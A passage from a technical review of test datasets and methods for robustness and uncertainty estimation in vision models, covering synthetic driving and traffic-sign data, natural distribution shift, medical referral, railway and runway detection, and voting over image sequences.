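Franchi and colleagues assume that unfamiliar weather causes aleatoric uncertainty and unfamiliar objects cause epistemic uncertainty. The assumption about weather is doubtful, because more training data cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, yet HRNet recovered most of its lost performance on ACDC after training on bad weather. Fog that completely hides a car causes aleatoric uncertainty, but a network's uncertainty about snow is mostly epistemic if its training data contained no snow. The subsets are still useful because researchers can measure the effects of weather and unknown objects separately and in combination.

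The rendering program simulates individual raindrops and the scattering of light in fog, but Franchi and colleagues chose the two strengths by eye. Scenes that look realistic to people can still differ from photographs in ways that greatly affect a network. A network trained on MUAD scored 16.7% on Cityscapes, compared with 76.8% for one trained on Cityscapes itself. Matching the colours of the MUAD images to Cityscapes raised the score to 32.1%, about the same as for a much larger dataset taken from a video game.

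### A synthetic counterpart to GTSRB

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) contains 105,500 rendered images of German traffic signs, 500 for each of 211 signs. The signs include the 43 classes in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and signs introduced in 2020.

Dirt and wear are hard to describe with rules, so the team trained an image-generating network on more than 200 worn signs, supplied with help from the city of Karlsruhe. The network turns a clean drawing of any sign into a used one. A simulator then places the sign on a pole, lights it with one of 327 recorded environments, often adds the shadow of a tree, and imitates camera faults such as noise and motion blur. The dataset lists the settings used for each image.

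Sielemann and colleagues measured realism by training the same classifier on different datasets and testing each version on the other datasets, using the 43 classes they share. CATERED is an earlier synthetic dataset made with CARLA.

| Training images | Tested on Synset | Tested on GTSRB | Tested on CATERED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synset | 99.5% | 98.3% | 84.4% |
| GTSRB | 89.4% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| CATERED | 50.0% | 76.4% | 86.1% |

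(These are the results for the more elaborate of two rendering programs.)

A classifier given no photographs of signs during this training correctly classified 98.3% of the real signs, far more than after training on CATERED. The worn textures probably helped, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. The remaining gap of 1.6 points matters because it means an error rate of 1.7% instead of 0.1%.

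For a test set, performance on synthetic signs after training on real ones matters more. The classifier trained on GTSRB misread 0.1% of the real signs and 10.6% of the synthetic ones. Using the synthetic images to predict its error rate on GTSRB would have given a figure about 100 times too high. The synthetic signs may be harder, as GTSRB contains few rare situations. Sielemann and colleagues acknowledge that test data must meet much higher requirements than training data, because results on test data must correspond to results on real images.

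A synthetic test can still show how a model responds to one changing condition. The team rendered signs with no, medium and strong motion blur and tested a classifier trained on GTSRB. Its robustness score, a statistically certified level of correct predictions, fell from 0.90 without blur to 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur. The share of evidence for each prediction that came from the sign instead of the background fell from 74% to 63% and 58%, so the blur changed what the classifier relied on more than it changed its predictions.

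The simulator does not model the reflective coating of signs, which limits its night images, and it does not simulate rain, fog or snow.

### Does artificial damage predict natural shift?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions to see whether models that withstand software-made noise and fog also withstand real changes. If they did, developers could skip most of the expensive recording. The artificial conditions include the corruptions from ImageNet-C, repainted images and deliberate attacks. For natural conditions, they used unaltered images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet.

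To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve to 78 ordinary models, relating accuracy on the standard images to accuracy on the shifted ones. They then defined

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy that the curve predicts.

For example, a large model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The curve predicted a loss of 8.6 points for an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the large model's effective robustness was 1.1 points.

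Among the models with special training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the benefit was small and did not appear in every case.

This result is narrower than it seems. ImageNetV2 consists of photographs that someone else selected at another time, with no added fog or darkness, so there is no obvious reason why resistance to noise should help on this dataset. Taori and colleagues also point out that they tested an average over many corruptions, and that individual corruptions may better predict particular natural shifts.

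Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced new natural test sets in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. One of them, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary classifier misclassified 63.9% of them. Training on artificially distorted images reduced this to 53.2%, while the error on normal photographs barely changed (7.9% before, 8.0% after). Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data reduced the ImageNet-R error only to 62.8%. The researchers also collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and report that results on artificial blur correlate with results on real blur.

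Another of their tests isolates a change of place. They trained classifiers on shopfronts photographed in North America in 2019 with a new camera system, then tested them on photographs that differed only in year, camera or country. The year and the camera made little difference. Error rates roughly doubled in France, and none of the distortion methods helped much.

Taori and colleagues analysed ImageNet-R in a later version of their paper and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same distortion method, so the two groups agree on more than their abstracts suggest. Training on artificially damaged images can help when a natural shift alters texture and fine detail, but it does not help a network recognise French shopfronts and presumably would not help a sign classifier recognise another country's signs.

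### The evidence from driving

Weather changes texture, contrast and fine detail, so artificial damage should predict it better than it predicts a change of country. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* tests this with segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues scored each network on corrupted Cityscapes images at medium strength and on ACDC, then correlated the two sets of scores:

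| Artificial corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. Two results were weak, plausibly because the artificial fog ignores distance and the brightness corruption, used as a substitute for night, makes images lighter rather than darker.

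The strong results have the problem that Taori and colleagues corrected for. The correlations compare raw scores, so a network that is better at everything raises them without being more robust. How much this matters depends on how closely each score follows accuracy on clean images. If both have a correlation of c with clean accuracy, the correlation that remains after removing its influence is

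(0.759 − c²) / (1 − c²).

The adjusted value, which the study does not report, would still be useful at 0.62 if c = 0.6, but it falls to 0.13 if c = 0.85, even lower than the figure for ImageNetV2. HRNet's poor result on ACDC despite its high score on Cityscapes suggests that c may not be very high, but one network is not enough to establish this.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* repeats the analysis on the same datasets. Both papers say that researchers do not need to go "into the wild" to capture shifted images, but the correlations for fog and night contradict this. Even a perfect correlation would only put networks in the right order, and a carmaker could not use it to work out how often a network fails in real snow.

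Sakaridis and colleagues also used ACDC to test networks trained on artificial fog. One trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6% on real fog, slightly below the 46.4% of RefineNet trained on clear images. Another, trained on both an improved version of the artificial fog and real foggy images, scored 51.2%. The real images may explain the higher score, although the methods also differed in other ways. Varied real data also helped on WildDash, where a network trained on the merged datasets of *MSeg* ranked first without training on any WildDash images. It scored 9.3 points higher than the best earlier model that also had not trained on them.

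*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests ImageNet classifiers on shifts applied in small steps and finds that the ranking of models can change with the strength of the shift, which an average score hides. It finds the same for ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. Adding CNS-Bench's synthetic images to the training data improved a classifier's accuracy on real shifted images, so such images can be useful for training even if they are poor for testing.

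*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares several ways of training vision transformers. The methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than under natural shift, and models that had learned from another network came last on ImageNet-C. Two of the methods had only one run each, and finishing the training raised one model's score by 6.1 points, more than the difference between the methods.

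Developers of driving systems can probably use artificial snow to compare networks before testing the best ones on real recordings, but for fog and night they need real images from the start.

### Whether better uncertainty estimates keep their lead

Deep ensembles were the most reliable method in the corruption tests of Ovadia and colleagues. Sun and colleagues and Franchi and colleagues tested the same idea on street scenes. All the networks below learned from images in normal conditions, and the figures are expected calibration errors in percent:

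| Test images | Plain network | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, clear day | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| SHIFT, average of six other conditions | 45.2 | 19.7 | 18.0 |
| BDD100K, clear day | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| BDD100K, average of six other conditions | 18.4 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| MUAD with DeepLabv3+, normal | 1.38 | 1.72 | 1.29 |
| MUAD with DeepLabv3+, strong bad weather | 45.67 | 38.46 | 45.00 |
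| MUAD with SegFormer, normal | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| MUAD with SegFormer, strong bad weather | 23.96 | 15.94 | 31.67 |

Only BDD100K consists of real photographs. The plain network was the best calibrated there on clear days and the worst on average in other conditions, so it did not keep its lead. The average also hides a split. The plain network remained the best in fog, in rain and at dawn or dusk, but had an error of 48.6% at night, compared with 39.8% for the ensemble. (The fog result is shaky, since Sakaridis and colleagues found only 23 foggy images among the BDD100K scenes with pixel labels.)

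Methods rank in the same order by average score in SHIFT and BDD100K, but the ensemble's advantage over the plain network shrinks from 27 points in the simulator to 0.9 on real images. Sun and colleagues conclude from the matching order that findings from the simulator transfer to the real world. However, a team that relied on SHIFT would expect a large benefit from training several networks and would get almost none on average.

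On MUAD, ensembles had the lowest calibration error in normal weather with both types of network. In strong fog, rain or snow, dropout had the lowest, and the SegFormer ensemble was worse calibrated than a single network. That ensemble was still the most accurate of the three SegFormer versions in that weather, with an average IoU of 31.7%, so a developer would have to choose between accuracy and calibration.

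The ranking also reversed for unknown objects. With SegFormer in normal weather, the ensemble separated unknown objects from known ones slightly better than the other methods, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88. In severe weather this fell to 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while dropout reached 0.70 and the plain network 0.66. The main benchmarks for unknown objects contain little bad weather, so a developer who chose a method by its score on them could pick the one that performs worst in severe weather.

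## Medical, railway and runway images, from 2021

Test datasets for medicine, railways and aviation have gaps similar to those for roads, but the consequences of an error differ. When a model is unsure about an image, an eye clinic can send the photograph to a doctor, while a train can do little except brake.

### Eye photographs and referral to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, built the RETINA Benchmark from two public collections of eye photographs. EyePACS, from the United States, has 35,126 training and 42,670 test images. APTOS, from India, supplies 2,929 test images, which are noisier and were taken with different equipment. Medical experts graded every image from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). The model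 only has to decide whether the disease threatens the patient's sight (grade 2 or higher).

The benchmark includes two kinds of distribution shift. In the country shift, a model trained on EyePACS classifies the Indian images. In the severity shift, a model trained only on images of grades 0 to 2 classifies 3,524 EyePACS images of grades 3 and 4. The severity shift simulates a situation where a developer has few severe cases to train on.

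Band and colleagues then test whether a model's uncertainty picks out the right cases for a doctor:

1. The model gives each image a probability of disease.
2. The entropy of this probability serves as the uncertainty. It is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and only 0.14 bits at 2% or 98%.
3. The most uncertain images, for instance half of them, go to a doctor.
4. The score counts only the images that the model keeps.

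Repeating this for every share of referred images gives a referral curve. The table shows three points on the curves for dropout, with the number of remaining errors worked out from the published accuracies:

| Test images | No referral | Half referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (42,670) | 90.9%, 3,883 errors | 97.4%, 555 errors | 98.1%, 243 errors |
| Severe cases (3,524) | 86.4%, 479 errors | 99.5%, 9 errors | 100.0%, no errors |
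| India (2,929) | 86.8%, 387 errors | 88.1%, 174 errors | 88.2%, 104 errors |

Sending a random half of the images to a doctor would leave half of the errors. Using dropout to choose which half to send left 14% of the errors on the American images and 2% on the severe cases, but 45% on the Indian images. Doctors in India would have to examine half of the photographs, and the model would still misjudge about one in eight of the rest.

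All the severe cases have the disease, so accuracy in that row is the share of cases the model detects, and a model that labelled every case "diseased" would score 100%. A clinic would also apply one threshold to all its patients instead of referring half of the severe ones. But dropout did well on a balanced mixture of severe and milder cases too, with an accuracy of 97.0% averaged over all referral rates.

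Without referral, the area under the ROC curve, a common summary of diagnostic tests, does not reveal the failure in India. It was 94.0% for dropout on the Indian images and 91.4% on the American ones. On the Indian images, it fell to 87.4% when half were referred to a doctor and to 65.3% when 70% were. Band and colleagues conclude that referral makes most models perform worse there.

That claim is too strong for dropout, whose accuracy rose slightly. A few confident errors in a small class can greatly reduce the area under the curve. Suppose 90 healthy and 10 diseased images remain after referral, and the model gives four of the diseased ones the same low scores as the healthy ones. Its accuracy is 96%, but the area is only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A plain network did get worse by both measures, and its accuracy on the Indian images fell from 86.2% without referral to 85.4% at a referral rate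 of 70%.

The best method also depended on the country. With half of the images referred, an ensemble of dropout networks was the most accurate on the American images, at 97.8%, but reached only 88.0% on the Indian ones. An ensemble of networks trained with variational inference reached 95.4% on the American images and 93.7% on the Indian ones. Rankings were similarly unstable in *MVC-Bench*, where deep ensembles were the most reliable method under artificial corruptions but no better than a single plain network on the severe cases.

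Band and colleagues also used 733 further Indian images to choose each method's settings, without training on them. This improved both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates on the Indian test images.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) had already combined the referral test with the Indian images. At the time, researchers often compared uncertainty methods on small tables of data with 4 to 16 inputs per example. Variational inference had ranked above dropout in such comparisons, but dropout gave better uncertainty estimates on the American eye photographs.

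Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters as the later ones and were less accurate, but their uncertainty was more useful on the Indian images. Referring half of these images raised the accuracy of their dropout ensemble from 79.4% to 87.1% on the rest, where 31% of its original errors remained. For the larger dropout ensemble of Band and colleagues, 48% remained.

Neither study can establish why the Indian images are difficult, because patients, equipment and image quality all change together and the benchmark uses no camera or clinic labels to separate their effects. The benchmark also treats each photograph separately, so it cannot test whether a second picture of the same eye would reduce the uncertainty.

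### Tissue slides from a new hospital

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets for testing distribution shift. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of small square patches from microscope images of lymph nodes. The model has to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently, and every patch is labelled with its hospital.

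According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the 302,436 training patches come from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the 85,054 test patches come from ten slides at a fourth. A fifth hospital supplies validation images for choosing a model's settings. Half of the patches in each set contain tumour tissue, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| Source of the images used to choose settings | Accuracy at the training hospitals | Accuracy at the new hospital |
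|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 98.7% | 65.8% |
| Separate validation hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |

With the separate validation hospital, the error rate rises from 6.8% to 29.7% at the new hospital. Results also vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Accuracy at the new hospital averages 70.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a method that gains five points in a single run may not be an improvement.

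The drop probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals. The patches used to evaluate the model on the three training hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which gives it an advantage there. New slides from those hospitals would allow a fairer comparison.

Band and colleagues criticize *WILDS* for not considering models' uncertainty. Later researchers have used its data to study uncertainty. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) includes Camelyon17 in a study of calibration. It describes the split as the official one but lists 78,301 test patches instead of 85,054, so its results may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

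### Two and a half minutes of railway data

Trains need about five times the braking distance of road vehicles, so their cameras have to show obstacles several hundred metres away. Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023) recorded railway scenes in Hamburg in September 2021 for *OSDaR23*. They mounted six colour cameras, three infrared cameras, six lidar scanners, a radar and position sensors on the front of a rail vehicle.

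The dataset has 45 short sequences with 1,534 labelled frames from each camera, or about two and a half minutes at ten frames per second. The 204,091 annotations cover 20 classes, and every object keeps the same ID throughout a sequence, so researchers can test tracking. They cannot test whether a system reads signals correctly, because the labels do not include a signal's state or the track it applies to.

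Tagiew and colleagues did not choose a specific target application, so nobody can check whether the recordings represent one. Their suggested split also does little to test a model in new places, because eight of the 15 test sequences come from longer recordings that also supply training data. Altona station, for instance, appears in two training sequences and one test sequence.

### Virtual obstacles on real railway lines

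Filming real obstacles in front of a train is dangerous, so RailGoerl24, a 2024 dataset of people on the rails, was often filmed with a train that was standing still or reversing. Researchers have therefore added obstacles to existing images. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) presents FishyRails, a test set of 7,142 images with pasted objects, and *SynRailObs* (2025) combines cut-out objects with frames from web videos. But it is hard to give a pasted object the right size, or to keep it in the same place from one frame to the next.

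Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026), in *OSDaR-AR*, solved part of this problem by adding rendered objects to the Hamburg sequences:

1. Merge the lidar scans into a 3D map and find the rails in it.
2. Rebuild the rails, platforms and poles as simple shapes in a game engine.
3. Place an object in this virtual scene and move a virtual camera along the train's path.
4. Adjust the object's brightness and blur, and copy it into each real frame.
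5. Change the lidar data by finding the points that the object would hide.

The dataset uses six objects: a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse and an Indian elephant. Only three sequences in OSDaR23 show a moving train for 100 frames, so the dataset built from them has 6 × 3 × 100 = 1,800 frames.

An object stays in place only if the virtual camera follows the real one exactly. To check this, Nesti and colleagues chose a fixed point in each scene, such as the top of a pole, and measured how far its rendered position was from the real one. Moving the recorded train positions onto the rails found in the 3D map reduced the average error on the high-resolution camera from 89 to 22 pixels in one sequence, but only from 78 to 77 pixels in another. If such errors remain in the finished images, a method that compares successive frames could detect the object's drift instead of the object.

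de Martino and colleagues tested their two small versions of PixOOD on this dataset in 2026, after training them on real railway scenes from the RailSem19 dataset. They scored the whole frame, not just the rails:

| Longer side of the image | DINOv2, AP | DINOv2, FPR95 | DINOv3, AP | DINOv3, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,792 pixels | 43.6% | 30.1% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| 896 pixels | 46.8% | 31.6% | 24.9% | 45.6% |
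| 640 pixels | 39.5% | 37.4% | 10.6% | 56.4% |

DINOv3 divides the image into larger patches, so it misses small objects when the resolution falls. Even the best version flags 30% of the normal pixels as obstacles to find 95% of the obstacle pixels. DINOv2 reaches 75 images per second on an onboard computer only at the lowest resolution, where its average precision is 39.5%.

These scores are far better than the near-zero scores on full frames of Lost and Found. Scoring the whole frame therefore does not by itself reduce a method's scores to near zero, although the two tests also differ in their obstacles and training data.

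Only the virtual objects are labeled as obstacles, so a network that correctly recognizes the virtual person may lose points for it, as with the children in Lost and Found. There are also only six objects, and a method that found all of them could still miss up to 39% of all kinds (with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for road obstacles).

### Wider boxes around railway signals

A system that reads a railway signal first has to locate it. If the predicted box cuts off one of the lamps, the next component may misread the signal. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) collected 1,395 images from videos of 25 French lines and used conformal prediction to widen the boxes of an existing detector, DiffusionDet. They wanted 90% of the detected signals to lie entirely inside their boxes, up from 10.6% before widening.

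They measured the error on each side of the box in the calibration images, as a share of the box's width or height. A box fails if the signal extends past any of its four sides, so they allowed each side a miss rate of 2.5%, for a total of at most 10%. The resulting margins were 22% of the width on the left, 21% on the right, 37% of the height at the top and 21% at the bottom. Adding them makes the box 1.43 times as wide and 1.58 times as high, so its area is 2.26 times as large. On the test images, these boxes enclosed 89.4% of the detected signals, while boxes enlarged by a fixed number of pixels enclosed 92.1%.

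In their larger study, with 3,414 images from 41 lines, Andéol and colleagues found that four separate margins are often wider than necessary. They replaced them with one margin based on the worst of the four errors. With fixed pixel margins, this reduced DiffusionDet's coverage from 96% to 92%, closer to the target, and its average widening factor from 1.88 to 1.53. (The paper describes this factor as a ratio of areas, but the formula gives a ratio of side lengths.)

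Because these guarantees leave out signals that the detector missed, Andéol and colleagues also tested one that includes them. On average over all images, at least 90% of an image's signals must lie entirely inside the predicted boxes. The table compares the widening that each guarantee required:

| Detector | Detected signals only | All signals |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet, no extra training | 1.53 | 3.22 |
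| DETR, trained further on signals | 1.61 | 3.36 |
| YOLOv5m, trained further on signals | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| YOLOv5m, no extra training | 1.35 | Impossible |

YOLOv5m looks best in the first column because it reports few boxes and places them accurately. Once missed signals count, each side of its boxes has to become 13 times as long, which makes them useless for locating anything. Without extra training, it finds nothing in so many images that enlarging its boxes cannot make up for the misses.

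The images vary in lighting, and their source videos identify the railway line, but the study reports no results by weather or time of day. The dataset also has no continuous sequences. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that a working system would need guarantees for streams of images, which will require new theory and new datasets.

### Runways from Google Earth and from real landings

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides images for detecting runways during approach and landing. Most are synthetic views based on Google Earth, and the rest are hand-labelled images from footage of real landings.

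The synthetic images need no manual labels. A program places a virtual camera in front of the runway and calculates where the runway's corners appear in the picture. Seen from straight ahead, the near end of the runway has a width in pixels of

focal length in pixels × runway width / distance.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, for example, a runway 45 metres wide appears 30 pixels wide from 3 km away and 90 pixels wide from 1 km. The same program can produce images from many positions at many airports, each with a known distance and angle.

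The real images make the task more realistic, but developers should report results on them separately because an overall score mostly reflects the synthetic images. Synthetic images can also be harder than real ones, as the synthetic traffic signs were for a classifier trained on GTSRB.

LARD is unusual in defining its target application scope, which includes a cone of permitted aircraft positions in front of the runway. *LARD 2.0* (2026) narrows this cone, divides it into segments and adds hundreds of major airports with several runways. Every runway has its own annotation, and labels show whether an image lies within the scope or in an extended version of it. A developer can therefore measure how quickly a detector's performance declines as the aircraft leaves the intended approach. The new version also compares general-purpose object detectors, because most earlier studies of vision-based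 landing did not release their models.

The position labels do not record the weather. Google Earth mostly shows places in clear daylight, so tests in fog, rain or darkness depend on the real footage. That footage also captures an aircraft's natural movement, while the program could in principle render a whole approach frame by frame.

### What can serve as a separate group

A test can show how a model will perform at a new hospital or railway line only if it includes enough hospitals or lines that are entirely absent from training and calibration. New images from a familiar hospital or line are not sufficient.

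| Group | Available for testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country (RETINA) | One | Patients, equipment and image quality change together |
| Hospital (Camelyon17) | One | Only ten slides |
| Railway line (signal study) | 41, but apparently not kept separate | Some lines share sections; all videos come from one uploader |
| Airport (*LARD 2.0*) | Hundreds | Mostly synthetic images |

By the same calculation as for the traffic signs in GTSRB, a model that works at the one hospital in the test could fail at up to 95% of all hospitals. A model that works on all 41 railway lines could fail on up to 7% of lines, and one that works at all 200 airports could fail at up to 1.5% of airports. The calculation is valid only if the hospitals, lines and airports are random samples, which is doubtful for lines that one person chose to film, perhaps with the same camera.

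Which group to hold out depends on where the model will be used. A company that sells software to new hospitals has to hold out some hospitals. A railway operator whose trains always use the same 41 lines can put images of every line in both the calibration and the test set, as long as the images cover the weather and the seasons, but it has to hold out some lines if it plans to add new ones.

Conformal prediction can give a guarantee for a new group, such as a railway line, if there are enough groups to calibrate on. The operator would set aside 20 lines that the detector was not trained on and find, for each line, the margin that encloses 90% of its detected signals. The 19th smallest of these 20 margins would, with a probability of at least 90%, enclose at least 90% of the detected signals on a new line, provided the new line is comparable to the others. This guarantee requires at least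 nine calibration groups, so Camelyon17, with five hospitals in total, is too small.

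## Sequences in place of single images, from 2022

A car's camera takes many pictures of a traffic sign as the car approaches. The sign appears larger in each successive picture, and a reflection or a moving wiper spoils only some of them. A system that combines the pictures should therefore make fewer mistakes than one that relies on a single picture.

How many fewer depends on whether the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose a classifier has a 5% risk of error on each of two images. If the errors are independent, it misreads both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If a dirty lens causes every error, it misreads either both images or neither, and the risk stays at 5%. For a correlation of ρ between the errors,

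risk that both answers are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where p is the risk for one image. With p = 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 gives 0.73%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 2.6%.

Darkness, rain and dirt hardly change in the second or two while a camera sees a sign, so strong correlations between successive images are likely. Researchers need a dataset that keeps each sign's images together and in order to measure these correlations.

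### Windows of two or three images

*Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* (2022) used sequences of two or three images to recognise German, Belgian and Italian signs. An ordinary classifier gave each image a probability for every class, and a second classifier made the final decision from the probabilities for the latest images. The team tried eight options for the second classifier, including a majority vote. They also tried a recurrent network, which processes the sequence directly.

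The Italian dataset, DITS, includes images taken at night and in fog. The best single-image classifier got 96.03% of the test images right, and several combinations got every series right with a window of three. But the test set has only 123 series, and the scores for windows of three are all whole percentages, which suggests that only 100 series were long enough to include. A perfect score on 100 series is compatible with an error rate of up to 3% (with 95% confidence).

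The Belgian images come in sets of three, taken at the same moment by different cameras. Adding the third image sometimes made the result worse. In one example, two clear views of a diamond-shaped sign each yielded a probability of 99.9% for the correct class, but a blurred view from another angle yielded "stop" as the most likely class. Every window that included the blurred view produced a wrong answer. The second classifier had evidently not learned to give less weight to a poor image.

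The German results are less informative because simple classifiers scored 100% on single GTSRB images with every set of features, so using windows could not improve accuracy. These perfect scores are suspicious, since the deep networks in the same study made errors on the same images, and texture features that scored 100% here reached only 80% on the Italian signs. Near-copies of the test images may have been in the training set.

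The team had also grouped the signs into nine broad categories by shape, colour and content, so mistaking one speed limit for another probably did not count as an error. They measured accuracy but not uncertainty.

Speed was another problem. With the largest network, a window of two took 1.6 seconds per new image on the team's computer. The team considers this acceptable because vehicles rarely sample more than one frame per second for sign recognition. But some GTSRB tracks last only 1.2 seconds, so a car sampling one frame per second would get only one or two images of those signs.

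### From single images to a vote

In 2023, Groß and colleagues extended the uncertainty wrapper, which had estimated the risk of error for each image separately, to series of images. Because the official GTSRB test set is shuffled, they divided the 1,307 training tracks at random into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. (These numbers leave one track unaccounted for.)

Each calibration and test track had 28 versions with different situation settings, and each version supplied a series of ten successive images. Motion blur and artificial backlight could change from image to image, while the other deficits stayed the same. The series started at random points so that the estimates would not depend on one range of distances. A series can span as little as 0.4 seconds.

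The classifier processes each image separately, and a buffer stores its predictions until the tracking component detects a new sign. The system reports the most frequent prediction so far and breaks ties in favor of the latest, so voting cannot change the result before the third image.

Voting lowered the average error rate over the ten positions from 7.89% to 5.57%. At the tenth image, the error rate was 3.69%. Comparing this with 7.89% would exaggerate the benefit of voting, because signs are larger in later images and the classifier misreads fewer of them even without voting.

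The vote would have worked much better if the errors had been independent. A wrong answer can win a vote over ten images only if the classifier misreads at least five. With independent errors and an average error rate of 7.89%, this would happen in at most about 0.05% of series. The observed rate was nearly 70 times as high.

### Estimating the risk of the combined answer

The vote changes the answer, so the system also needs a new estimate of its risk. Suppose a car approaches a sign and the single-image wrapper gives these estimates:

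| Image | Answer | Stated risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed limit 30 | 12% |
| 2 | Speed limit 80 | 20% |
| 3 | Speed limit 80 | 5% |
| 4 | Speed limit 80 | 3% |

The vote gives "speed limit 80". Groß and colleagues compared several rules for combining the four risks:

- **Naive:** multiply them, which gives 0.0036%. This assumes independent errors. The rule even multiplies in the risk of the first image, which gave a different answer.
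- **Opportune:** take the lowest, 3%. This works if no estimate is ever too low, but if some are, the rule tends to pick them.
- **Worst-case:** take the highest, 20%. One bad view at a distance then keeps the risk high for the rest of the approach.

Their own method, the timeseries-aware wrapper, calculates four features of the series instead:

- **Ratio:** the share of answers that agree with the vote, here 3/4.
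- **Length:** the number of images so far, 4.
- **Size:** the number of different answers, 2.
- **Cumulative certainty:** the sum of 1 minus the risk over all images that agree with the vote, here 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.97 = 2.72.

A decision tree uses these features and the quality deficits of the current image. As before, the wrapper gives an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf, but it now counts errors in the voted answer. If dirt on the lens ruins all ten images and the voted answer is wrong, that error raises the bound, so the wrapper does not have to assume that successive errors are independent.

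| Answer and risk estimate | Brier score | Variance | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0726 | 0.0651 | 0.00094 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, risk of the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.0526 | 0.0487 | 0.00112 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, naive rule | 0.0490 | 0.0526 | 0.0434 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, opportune rule | 0.0481 | 0.0526 | 0.0466 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
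| Vote, worst-case rule | 0.0588 | 0.0526 | 0.0488 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, timeseries-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0526 | 0.0346 | 0.00101 | 0.0 |

The Brier score fell from 0.0661 to 0.0356. Slightly more than half of the improvement came from the vote, which reduced the number of errors, and the rest came from better risk estimates. The new wrapper explained about a third of the variance, up from about a tenth for the single-image wrapper.

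The naive rule has a better Brier score than the worst-case rule, but its overconfidence is about 10,000 times as high. Nearly all of its unreliability comes from understating risks, as expected of a rule that treats related errors as independent.

The new wrapper assigned its lowest risk, 0.72%, to 65.9% of the test cases. The single-image wrapper's lowest risk was more than twice as high and applied to only about half as many cases. With the new wrapper, a car could therefore act on far more predictions without slowing down or waiting for another view.

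Most of the improvement in the risk estimates came from the ratio, which alone lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 without any series features to 0.0370. Adding cumulative certainty lowered it to 0.0356, the same as using all four features. Length alone was useless because it contains no information about whether the answers agree.

### What 392 signs can support

The test set has the same problem with copies as the calibration set, since it is built from only 392 physical signs, about nine per class. If all 10,976 series were independent, the error rate of 3.69% at the tenth image would have a margin of about 0.4 percentage points (two standard errors). If the classifier always got all 28 versions of a sign right or all of them wrong, the margin would be 1.9 points. The improvement from voting is more certain than either margin suggests, because Groß and colleagues measured both error rates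 on the same images.

The stated risk of 0.72% is more sensitive to this problem. Its group probably contains around 70,000 calibration images, so the observed error rate must be only slightly below the bound, perhaps 0.6%. With 392 independent examples and the same observed rate, the bound would be about 3%. However, the wrapper was not overconfident on the test signs.

Groß and colleagues expect the results to carry over to natural images. Mishra and colleagues' findings give some support to the vote, but not to the risk estimates. On 50,732 frames of real video from Indian roads, combining the latest five classifications of each sign raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points and added only 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame. Existing models scored 20 to 30 points lower in mean average precision on these videos than on still images, so scores on selected images had greatly overstated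 how well the models would work in a car.

Their system also locks a label once enough recent answers agree with sufficient confidence, and then changes it only on strong contrary evidence. This prevents the label from flickering, but makes it depend on earlier frames. If the classifier is confidently wrong, as it was about the decorative roadside board, the lock can carry that error into later frames.

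### Five networks taking turns

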